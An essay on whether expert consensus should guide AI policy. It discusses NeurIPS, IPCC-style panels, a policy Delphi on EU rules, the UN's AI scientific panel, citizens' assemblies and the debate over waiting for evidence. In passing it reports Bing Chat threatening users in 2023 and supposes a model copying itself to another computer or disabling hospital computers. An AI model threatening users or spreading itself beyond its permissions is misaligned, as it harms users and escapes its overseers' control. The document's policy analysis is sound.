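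In the same article, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson defended Anthropic, saying it had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to this vision. The article doesn't present this as a reply to the statement, and the quoted words don't address the charges about pledges and lobbying. Readers can check the charge about pledges without relying on how many people signed the statement. In February 2026, Anthropic did drop its unilateral commitments to pause, though people can disagree about how much less safe that makes the company.

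### The case for seeking agreement anyway

If scientists never say jointly what they have settled, a minister or lobbyist can find an expert to support almost any position. A joint conclusion makes this somewhat harder. It also spares officials from judging technical disputes themselves, which they usually can't do well.

Bommasani offers two examples of AI rules that depend on such conclusions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols that reflect "the state of the art", but scientists haven't agreed on what that is. A US executive order under President Biden required developers to report safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers think such thresholds work if regulators design them well, while others think computing power is a poor guide to risk. Agreement on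 either question would help even people who disagree about how strict the law should be.

He wants the NeurIPS conference to organise the work. It had more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, draws people from across the field and already has tools for public review. His model is the IPCC, where governments and organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau of experts picks authors for their expertise and for a spread of regions, institutions and disciplines. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the consensus. The veto protects better against false statements than against omissions, because deleting a contested point doesn't misrepresent what the authors agree on.

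Bommasani suggests starting small. A standing group could work on consensus all year, and the conference could invite papers that try to resolve disputes and hold debates on contested questions, surveying members before and after. The surveys are the best part of the plan because they would show how opinion changed, while a published joint statement would give only the final position. If agreement rose from 50% to 80% after a debate, everyone would know that three in ten members had changed their position and could ask them why.

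He answers the objection that AI researchers are too divided by pointing out that climate scientists also disagreed strongly and reached consensus through sustained effort. People who can't agree on how dangerous AI is might still agree on how to measure the danger, or on which experiment would reduce their uncertainty. He is less convincing on two other points. NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, and he expects rules like those it uses for reviewing papers to control the conflict of interest. But those rules let a reviewer with a conflict pass the paper to somebody else, and NeurIPS can't pass the assessment of its sponsors' business to another field. He also suggests that parallel efforts may do harm by fragmenting the collective view. But separate efforts help establish whether a claim is true, because two groups with different members who independently reach the same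 answer are better evidence than one large group.

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that demanding unanimity damages science because it gives the majority a reason to pressure dissenters and the group a reason to hide any who won't change their minds. They defend a kind of agreement that doesn't require everyone to be persuaded, in which a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it. In their view, a minority that the majority has to take seriously improves that discussion, and its continued presence is a sign that the group tested the conclusion.

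They propose "deliberative acceptance", a version of Gilbert's joint acceptance. Once the minority has had a proper hearing, it agrees to let a position stand as the group's, and the group reports how far its members still disagree. The radiation committee could have done this by jointly recommending a limit of 10 roentgens and printing Muller's and Wright's views of the harm side by side. Officials would have had the same limit and much better information about how far to rely on it.

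If a report publishes dissent, opponents of regulation can quote it. Companies have long used scientific doubt to delay rules, and one dissenting paragraph may get as much attention as the rest of the report. But if the report conceals the dissent, it may come out later, as it did with radiation, and people who feel misled may then distrust the sound parts too. Reporting the size of the minority as well as its arguments would reduce the risk of misuse, because "two of our 40 members disagree" is harder to exploit than "some experts disagree".

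### Consensus conferences

From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health ran conferences where a panel tried to settle disputed medical questions in less than three days. The panel's members were supposed to have no stake in the dispute. They listened to specialists, withdrew to write a statement, often working late into the night, and presented it on the last morning.

Miriam Solomon, who thinks scientists should usually stay divided among competing theories, argues in *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015) that these conferences typically took place after the specialists had more or less agreed, when it was too late to resolve anything. They mainly told other doctors about a conclusion the research community had reached by itself. Holding them earlier wouldn't necessarily have helped, because if the evidence doesn't yet favour one answer, a tired panel with a deadline can reach agreement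 only by some means other than evidence. Solomon is also wary of group discussion in general, because members pressure each other and keep doubts to themselves. She sees more promise in collecting people's judgments separately and combining them.

In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (2016), Jacob Stegenga argues that participants in a conference that weighs evidence should consider all the available evidence and judge it by several relevant standards, such as how well a study was designed and how closely its subjects resemble the people who will be affected. The process should also constrain their conclusions, so that people who assess the same evidence reach similar views. From two examples, Stegenga concludes that conferences can readily take in varied evidence and apply many standards, but have more trouble producing the constraint, even though their purpose is agreement. This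 makes sense because the more standards people apply, the more ways they have to weigh them differently. If one panel trusts laboratory tests of an AI model and another trusts records of real accidents, each could reach a consensus that contradicts the other's.

Solomon's criticism is a good reason to be careful about what a NeurIPS process would try to settle. Researchers are still arguing about which AI evaluations to trust, so a conference in the next year could influence the debate, but it could also force an answer too soon. Researchers could publish a joint statement of their disagreements and the experiments that would resolve them at any time, without anyone having to give in.

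### Ways to keep dissent visible

Minority reports are the oldest remedy for hidden dissent. In January 1997, an NIH panel concluded that the evidence didn't justify advising all women in their forties to have mammograms. Its published statement included a minority report from members who thought the panel had understated the benefits, so readers could see both the objection and the reasons for it. But someone has to be willing to write a minority report, and a junior researcher who disagrees with a famous chair may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. The lack of one is therefore poor evidence that everyone agrees.

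The IPCC uses standard confidence language, in which "likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. This lets authors include points they would otherwise have to drop. In discussing the ice sheets in its 2021 report, the IPCC wrote that it couldn't rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and labelled the statement low confidence. A planner choosing where to build a power station would learn more from that than from the 2007 range.

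However, confidence language describes the state of the evidence and can hide a split among members, just as a mean can. Publishing every member's answer anonymously would show the split, but not why members disagree or whether those who gave the same answer have the same reasons.

A policy Delphi collects the reasons experts disagree. Murray Turoff introduced it in 1970 for questions with no single correct answer. The organisers look for people who are likely to disagree and ask them separately how desirable, feasible and important each option is. A split panel counts as a success if readers can see where its members disagree and why. Officials still have to choose among the options, so the method suits an early stage of policymaking better than a regulator's final decision.

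### A policy Delphi on European AI rules

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AI governance in the European Union. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and people from industry. Twenty-two answered the first round. Nineteen answered the second, 12 of whom had also answered the first, so 29 experts took part in total. Each question had a box for comments.

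Their main result is a gap between what the experts wanted and what they expected. Most of the experts (86%) considered robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only just over a quarter thought it likely. Nearly half wanted safety concerns to lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models within a few years, while 9% (two people) expected this. About four-fifths thought AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, which nobody considered desirable.

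In a survey that asked only which policies governments should pursue, someone who wants a global treaty but thinks it hopeless might answer "no", and so might someone who thinks it a bad idea. Asking about desirability and probability separately distinguishes these two views. The low probabilities given to a treaty are forecasts of what governments will do and don't show that a treaty is impossible. If officials read them as a reason not to try, the forecasts could become partly self-fulfilling.

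Even this study has a rule that can make a divided panel look united. Ojanen and colleagues add together the two neighbouring ratings with the most answers and call the result high consensus if it reaches 80%. On whether governments would severely restrict larger models, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% were neutral, so the study records a high consensus of "neutral to unlikely". Half of the people in that consensus didn't lean either way. The study prints the full distribution beside the label, so a careful reader can see this.

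The experts agreed most clearly that keeping the EU's AI Act up to date depends on giving regulators enough resources to enforce it. Of the 18 people who answered, 84% rated this important, compared with 61% for a definition of AI that isn't tied to particular technologies. Four-fifths of the second-round panel also rejected continuing to rely on industry self-regulation. But only one of its 19 members came from industry, and the researchers acknowledge that the panel's makeup may have increased its faith in formal regulation. With so few people, one person's answer changes a result by about five percentage points.

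The panel changed between rounds, which limits what the second round can add. Ojanen and colleagues let new people join to widen the range of views, and they didn't send back the first round's results in full, partly because newcomers would have had no earlier answers to revise. This shielded the experts from the influence of the group's median, but it also gave them little chance to answer one another's arguments, which is a main purpose of a policy Delphi. The researchers saw no systematic difference between returning and new members, but a comparison of 12 people with seven could detect only a very large one.

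The experts gave similar scores for the size of AI's risks, but their comments showed that they had different risks in mind. Some were thinking of harms in the next few years, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and others of threats to human survival. A report with only the scores would have shown a panel in broad agreement, even though the two groups could want a regulator to spend its money on entirely different things.

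## Whether expert agreement gives political legitimacy

Whether an expert panel is correct about AI, whether people trust it, and whether it has the right to make binding decisions are separate questions. Suppose 90 of 100 experts concluded that no company should release a powerful AI model until outside auditors had tested it. A company that disagreed would have no duty to comply until somebody with the right to make binding decisions adopted the rule.

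Political legitimacy is the right to decide, and people can have it even when they are wrong. An elected parliament that passes an audit law has the right to do so even if the law achieves nothing. An expert panel does not gain this right by winning people's confidence, but the two are easy to confuse because diplomats and journalists often use "legitimacy" to mean something closer to trust.

### Estlund's argument against rule by experts

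David Estlund, the philosopher behind the opinion-leader example, breaks the case for rule by experts into three claims in *Democratic Authority* (2008):

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that doesn't depend on who made them.
2. A few people know better than everyone else which decisions those are.
3. Because they know better, those people have the right to rule the rest.

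Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others, since otherwise there would be no point in consulting experts. He is also willing to grant that some people know better than others which decisions those are, since it's hard to believe that everyone understands AI or justice equally well. But he argues that it doesn't follow that these people should have power over everyone else. They may be right about what should be done and still have no right to impose it, just as a dietician may know exactly what you should eat and still have no right to lock your fridge.

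Something else has to justify the power, and Estlund thinks it must be a reason acceptable to every qualified (roughly, reasonable) point of view. Rule by experts fails this test because somebody has to choose the experts, and any choice is open to reasonable objection. Suppose a government gave extra votes on AI policy to people with degrees in machine learning. A critic could point out that this group is richer, more male and more likely to own shares in AI companies than the population as a whole. Adjusting the votes for income, sex and shareholdings wouldn't end the dispute, since the critic could still reasonably suspect a shared bias that nobody has measured. Giving everyone an equal vote avoids the dispute because it doesn't involve ranking anyone.

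Estlund argues that democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a coin toss would, and better ones than any other arrangement that all qualified people could accept. Fairness alone is not enough, because choosing policies by coin toss would also be fair. Expert advice can help a democracy decide better than these alternatives without giving the experts a right to rule.

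The weakest part of the argument is the word "qualified". A defender of rule by experts could say that refusing to recognise real expertise is unreasonable, so the refusal wouldn't count. That reply is more convincing in a field with a public record of success than in AI governance, where people still disagree about who the experts are.

### Arguments for giving experts power

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people with more knowledge. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he argues that ignorant or biased people have no right to rule others, not that experts have a right to rule. He compares badly informed voters to a jury that convicts someone without listening to the evidence. Few people would think the defendant had a duty to accept that verdict.

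Most voters know little about how AI models work, but even if that disqualifies them from governing AI, it doesn't follow that an expert panel is qualified. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical participant did no better than simple rules such as extending the current trend, and forecasting is only part of what a ruler would need to do well. Someone would also have to write the test that separates informed voters from ignorant ones, and a test about biological weapons would give power to different people than a test about biased hiring software would.

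Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by judging for themselves. A lorry driver who wants to cross a bridge safely does better to obey the engineer's weight limit than to inspect the bolts. The engineer's knowledge gives the limit authority here because the driver and the engineer both want a safe crossing. A panel's finding that a model can help people make a virus might have that kind of authority for almost everyone, but its advice to delay a medical model for a year might not have it for a patient who would rather take the risk.

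Emergencies make a stronger case for expert authority, and Estlund accepts it. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but Estlund thinks refusing to agree would be wrong and so wouldn't remove the duty to obey. But this authority is narrow, because everyone wants the injured to survive, nobody has time to vote, and the attendant's power ends when the ambulances arrive. An engineer who knew how to stop an AI system from disabling hospital computers might briefly have similar authority. A dispute about licensing AI companies lasts for years, which leaves time for a vote.

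It also matters who declares the emergency. If a panel could gain power by declaring one, only the panel's own judgment would justify that power. Even governments can act too freely. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises a US Commerce Department directive that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide in June 2026. The paper objects that officials imposed and reversed the 18-day suspension at their own discretion instead of following a process set by statute.

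### Powers that a legislature gives to experts

Elected bodies can avoid most of these problems by delegating limited powers to experts in advance. Legislatures already let central banks set interest rates and medicines agencies approve drugs. The experts' right to decide then comes from the law, and the legislature can take it back.

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, gives a small power to a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. It can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, which would place extra duties on the developer. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons.

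After an alert, the Commission may demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The panel can't do any of this itself, and the Commission doesn't have to act. But an alert may be hard to ignore, because officials who did nothing would have to explain themselves if the model later caused harm. The Act requires the experts to be independent of AI developers and to publish their declarations of interests.

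An open letter signed by the same scientists, with the same evidence, would have none of these legal effects, because they come entirely from the statute. But critics of the EU can still object that the panel is only remotely accountable to voters, who don't directly elect the Commission that appoints its members.

### Citizens choose the aims and experts the means

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose a society's aims, including how to trade one aim against another, while officials and experts work out the means. This division of labour keeps citizens in charge without requiring them to learn how to run a central bank or test an AI model.

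In his later work, Christiano treats expert agreement as a filter. Politicians can choose among theories that informed specialists take seriously, but they shouldn't build policy on one that nearly all specialists reject. Citizens can't check the specialists directly, so he relies on rival parties and interest groups with their own experts, and on people who understand enough of two fields to convey arguments between them.

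The division works well when the means have few side effects. AI is a harder case. Suppose citizens want to stop AI from helping terrorists to make biological weapons, and experts consider four ways of doing it:

| Means | Who bears much of the cost | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|
| License a few developers | New companies | Regulators and licensed companies |
| Ban free release of powerful models | People who adapt those models, many of them in poorer countries | Companies that sell access |
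| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Biology labs and DNA suppliers | Health and security agencies |
| Monitor what users ask | Users, who lose privacy | AI companies and police |

If the experts agreed that a ban would cut the risk by 40% and DNA screening would cut it by 35%, they might recommend the ban. But that choice would also affect whether a clinic in Uganda can adapt a free model to its own language or has to rent one from an American company. Citizens who chose only the aim would have had no say in that. Christiano can fairly reply that access and privacy are aims too, so citizens should decide how much weight they get. But this requires consulting citizens again once the experts have worked out what each option would do.

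*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of policy measures depends heavily on how public support, cost and harm reduction are weighted. Members of the public proposed and rated measures against three harms from AI in the media, including political manipulation. The researchers, whose fields include law, journalism and policy, rated the cost of each measure. A language model then estimated how much various combinations would reduce the harm as ordinary people perceive it. Equal weights favoured only a few popular, low-cost measures. The selection was much larger and more varied when harm reduction had priority.

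Two of the measures against manipulation show the trade-off between public support and cost. Teaching digital literacy in schools scored 18.04 for public support and 3 for cost, the top of the normal range. Having social media companies give users more control over their feeds scored 14.66 and 1.75. If both reduced the harm equally, teaching digital literacy would rank first unless a point of cost counted for more than about 2.7 points of public support, and technical knowledge can't determine how much a point of cost should count.

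Values also entered through the cost ratings. Any expert could mark a measure as unworkable, and they did so for legal action against news organisations that spread fake news. Barnett and colleagues explain that government punishment of fake news would interfere with free speech and a free press. Many people would agree, but this is a judgment about rights, and it was included in the calculation as a cost.

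### Advising on options and arguing for one

Experts can help citizens and politicians choose by setting out several options. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes an issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choice to a preferred option, from an honest broker, who tries to widen the choice or at least make it clearer. If asked where to eat, an advocate recommends one restaurant, while an honest broker provides a guide to all the restaurants in town. Pielke also describes two roles further from the decision, the science arbiter, who answers decision-makers' factual questions, and the pure scientist, who publishes research without considering its use.

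Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts present a political preference as something the science requires. An AI researcher who says "I think we should ban this" makes clear that the opinion is their own. Saying "The evidence shows that we must ban this" instead hides the researcher's judgment about what would be worth giving up for a ban.

How much experts can settle depends on whether people share an aim. Pielke imagines people in a building deciding whether to shelter from a tornado. They all want to live, so reliable information about its path more or less decides the matter. Information does much less to settle a dispute over abortion, because people's values conflict. Among questions about AI, whether a model leaks patients' records is close to the tornado case, and whether children should have AI companions is closer to the abortion dispute.

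A broker has to choose which options go in the guide, and a single expert will usually leave some out without noticing. Pielke therefore thinks committees with varied members are better suited to the role.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The United Nations has tried to build such a committee for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members serving three-year terms. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) require the panel to assess existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and bar UN employees.

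An open call that autumn brought in more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose 40 people for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. He also considered governments' nominations. The General Assembly then voted on the list as a whole, so no state could remove an individual.

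The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour in February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the assembly's 193 members cast no vote. According to the Inquirer, America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing his management role at a state-owned bank.

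The vote gives the panel a legitimate claim only to writing reports for the UN. It doesn't give the panel a right to bind anyone, because the resolution grants no such power. The vote also doesn't measure public opinion, since each state has one vote whatever its population and some of the governments voting hold no free elections.

The UN panel is far more international than the one assembled by Saeri and colleagues. Eight of the UN's 40 members are nationals of African countries, while only two experts on the other panel gave Africa as their region. But nationality is an imperfect guide to where people work. Eight UN panel members hold posts at American universities, according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, and only two of those eight are listed as Americans.

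### What the panel's first report says

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, about four months after the panel first met. It warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than people can measure or govern them. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

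Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel's mandate was to document disagreement as well as consensus, but that its report smooths over the disagreement. Their complaint is mostly fair. In a section on gaps in the evidence, the panel acknowledges that economists' forecasts diverge and that the risk of AI-assisted pandemics is poorly understood, but these are disagreements and uncertainties in the wider literature. Readers can't tell where the 40 members themselves disagreed. When the General Assembly appointed them, the British delegate urged them to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

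The report mostly keeps to its non-prescriptive mandate, though some passages lean towards particular policies. It calls sustained dialogue between AI developers, states and scientists "critical", and suggests a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. It lists other venues too, as an honest broker would, but UN staff run the panel's secretariat, so the UN has an interest in that option. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* also attributes to the panel a proposal for a Global AI Fund, run with the UN's help. The article points out that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models.

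Even a definition can have political effects. The UN panel's report describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and that the omission will carry over into policy. He concedes that the report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The definition also probably matters less than he suggests, because a law can place duties on developers however it defines AI.

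At the launch, Guterres went further than the panel, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The report had described a risk in acting too early as well as one in acting too late, and the 40 scientists hadn't chosen between them. That choice is a political judgment, which a Secretary-General may voice in his own name.

The co-chairs have also taken political positions. Yoshua Bengio signed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, launched a campaign for international "red lines" on AI in a UN speech a month earlier. People can be advocates in one role and brokers in another, but the co-chairs' advocacy gives readers a reason to ask how the panel chose its priorities. Tucker and colleagues think the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some prominent members.

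### Independence from governments

The UN panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations. By contrast, governments must approve each IPCC summary line by line.

Line-by-line approval by governments has removed some content from IPCC summaries. In 2014, governments deleted charts of emissions by country income group from a summary, although the charts stayed in the full report. Robert Stavins, an economist who led the chapter on international cooperation, saw them cut most of the summary's text on his subject. He suggested renaming the "Summary for Policymakers" the "Summary *by* Policymakers." But approving every line also makes it harder for governments to dismiss the findings later.

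States disagreed over how much influence governments should have when they negotiated the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The negotiators could not agree, so they settled on a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would set its rules.

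Governments do not edit the panel's report line by line, so they also do not commit to its findings as they would if they had approved the text. This seems a good trade-off for a body that only reports evidence. The panel can also publish every year, whereas an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. But governments still influence what the panel covers. The resolution excludes military uses of AI, so the report leaves out autonomous weapons, which many people would rank high among AI risks.

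### Company employees and conflicts of interest

States agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet Oweke points out that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American ones: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, which also develops AI models.

Including such people makes sense because companies know things about their models that outsiders don't. But it can create a conflict of interest when the report discusses their employers' products. A section on open-source AI calls Meta's Llama models "powerful" and Alibaba's Qwen family "highly competitive", and mentions Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat. Three of those companies employ a panel member, and another member founded Alibaba's cloud business. Any history of open models would probably include most of these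 names, but the report doesn't explain whether members stepped aside when the panel discussed their own employers.

The General Assembly required candidates for the UN panel to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and after appointment, but it didn't require publication. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and with the IPCC, where a committee reviews confidential declarations. They want the UN panel to publish its members' interests and adopt rules for when members must withdraw. They also want the amount and conditions of each donation to the panel made public. Its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. They stress that these gaps aren't evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

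*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, Byline Times, September 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. That admission matters for trust because the UN had presented disclosure as the safeguard of the panel's impartiality, but it doesn't show that any finding is wrong. A member with ties to Anthropic's funders might treat the company too leniently, or might share those funders' worries about AI and overstate the danger. Published declarations would let readers check the relevant passages for either bias.

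### Whose values existential-risk research represents

Outlook, as well as money, can separate experts from the public. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field of existential risk studies grew up around an unrepresentative outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the transhumanist hope that humans will become something better, the view that we should maximise total well-being, and the belief that effects on the far future matter most. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a leading transhumanist association, 90% were men.

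In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that existential-risk scholars are an elite as the political theorist Hélène Landemore defines it, a group that random selection would be unlikely to produce and that has power to make decisions. To the objection that these people are only scholars, they reply that a report by the UN Secretary-General took up the field's ideas and that think tanks pass its advice to the British government. They think it risky to give a small minority special influence over humanity's future, and they want public deliberation to help decide which risks are worth taking.

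Defenders can reply that people don't need the techno-utopian outlook to worry about extinction. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on prevention. If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, then a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance that all 340 million Americans die is worth $3.4 trillion, even without counting future people. This argument depends on the size of the risk, which is also disputed, but not on unusual values.

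Another reply is that present voters are unrepresentative too. If a decision affects people born in 2200, a referendum excludes most of those with something at stake. That is a reason to consider future people's interests, but it doesn't give today's philosophers a right to speak for them, and Estlund's question applies again.

Cremer and Kemp's charge is much stronger against policy advice than against factual findings. A researcher with unusual values can still show that a model copies itself to another computer, but their view that society should give up ten years of medical progress to prevent this deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

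### Where the public and AI experts differ

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts many of the same questions. Pew didn't weight the expert sample, so the second column describes only the experts who answered.

| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
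| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| US regulation of AI will not go far enough | 58% | 56% |

The experts may be more hopeful than the public because they know more, or because they chose the field and earn their living from it. Each group could also be right about its own prospects. About three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public, and an AI engineer and a call-centre worker have good reasons to expect different things. The two groups hardly differed on whether regulation would be too weak. A government that wanted stricter rules could have cited either group, while one that wanted to speed up AI in the workplace would have had support from most of the experts but little from the public.

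The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement is unusual in treating scientific consensus and public buy-in as separate conditions, which correspond roughly to being right and having the public's permission.

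The statement doesn't define "broad" scientific consensus or "public" support. If "broad" meant 90% of researchers, 11% could keep the ban in place forever, even if almost everyone else wanted it lifted. "Public" could mean Americans or the whole world, and a superintelligence built in one country might affect people everywhere. The statement also requires public support for lifting the ban without saying how the public would approve imposing it. The Institute published a poll in which 64% of American adults thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or should never be built. A poll can show that a ban would be popular, but legislators would still have to pass it.

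### What citizens' assemblies have added

Polls record what people think before they have looked into a question. Citizens' assemblies and juries bring together people chosen largely by lot, give them time with experts and ask for recommendations. In 2019, two juries of 18 people each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days weighing the accuracy of AI systems against how easily their decisions can be explained. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the juries generally preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight. Britain's data-protection regulator used the results when preparing its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

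The jurors contributed to the division of labour by judging what a rejected job applicant is owed, which they could do without knowing how a neural network works. An expert panel asked whether AI "should be explainable" might have agreed on one answer for all four cases.

Later assemblies took on broader questions. An eleven-member People's Panel followed events around the 2023 Bletchley summit and asked for citizens to have a continuing role in governing AI. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents in early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, to discuss what Europe should do about AI. Recommendations this broad are harder to trace into policy than the juries' answers to four specific cases.

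Estlund's question also applies to assemblies, since nobody elected their members. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that asking the public to defer to a small group of informed citizens is no more democratic than asking it to defer to experts. After five days of study, the jurors no longer think quite like the people they were chosen to resemble. Lafont would use assemblies to inform public debate and challenge majority opinion, and leave binding decisions to institutions accountable to all voters. A parliament considering mandatory audits could ask an expert panel what audits catch and ask a citizens' jury how long patients should wait for a safer model. It could then publish both answers before voting.

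## When expert agreement should change a policymaker's decision

A parliament that has heard from experts still has to decide how far to rely on them, and whether to vote now or wait until they know more. Waiting is also a decision, even if it seems prudent when the evidence is thin, and people who want AI regulated disagree about when waiting is right.

### The dispute over waiting

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. He said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

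In his later paper on NeurIPS, Bommasani asks policymakers to highly value scientific consensus and rigorous evidence, by which he means information from transparent, replicable and sound methods. He admits that both often arrive slowly, but still thinks it is better to pursue them aggressively, because governments could then prioritize measures that are technically feasible and supported by research.

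Rules based on computing power show what can go wrong when a government commits itself early. The European Union and the Biden administration both singled out models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers then found that they could improve a model by letting it compute for longer while answering, and a training threshold doesn't count that extra computation. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that more efficient training methods also make such thresholds go out of date quickly. A legislature that writes a fixed threshold into law may therefore regulate the wrong models.

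Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the missing evidence may not turn up while governments wait. Developers hold much of it and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report, so outside researchers learned little about the cause. Some dangers also don't show up in past results. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it.

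Casper and colleagues also warn that demands for more evidence suit companies that would rather have no rules. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Strong studies had linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the first warning label required by Congress came only in 1966. They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies or related businesses that the article didn't disclose. That is a good reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't refute the case for a high standard of evidence.

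The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. Tobacco is a famous case because the danger was real, and waiting always looks foolish when we consider only real dangers. A fair test would include false alarms, where early rules would have cost a lot and prevented nothing. Some readers of a draft of the California report, which also uses tobacco as an example, asked for more examples of failed policies.

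Casper and colleagues' main contribution is to separate substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which produces the missing information. They list 15 such process measures.

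The two sides are fairly close on bans. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the first International AI Safety Report, which warned of the dangers of acting too early and too late. They disagree about which mistake to fear more. An unnecessary rule costs developers and their customers money for no benefit, and it may be hard to repeal. Acting too late means people suffer harm that the rule would have prevented, and that harm may be irreversible.

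Casper and colleagues think a needless registration rule would do practically no harm, since it would only mean extra paperwork for some companies. Someone who expects the paperwork to grow, or to favour large companies with many lawyers, would want better evidence even for a registration rule. Casper and colleagues answer that if process rules do lead to stricter ones, it will be because the new information persuaded policymakers. This is a good answer if policymakers respond to the information itself, but they may instead respond to one alarming headline about it.

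### Five questions to ask about a panel's agreement

An official doesn't have to settle this dispute in general to decide what to do with a particular finding. It helps to ask five questions, in this order:

1. Is the claim about facts, forecasts, means or aims?
2. Does the panel have expertise in that kind of claim?
3. Would differently selected experts agree?
4. Does the agreement rest on evidence that other people can inspect?
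5. Would the decision change if the panel were wrong?

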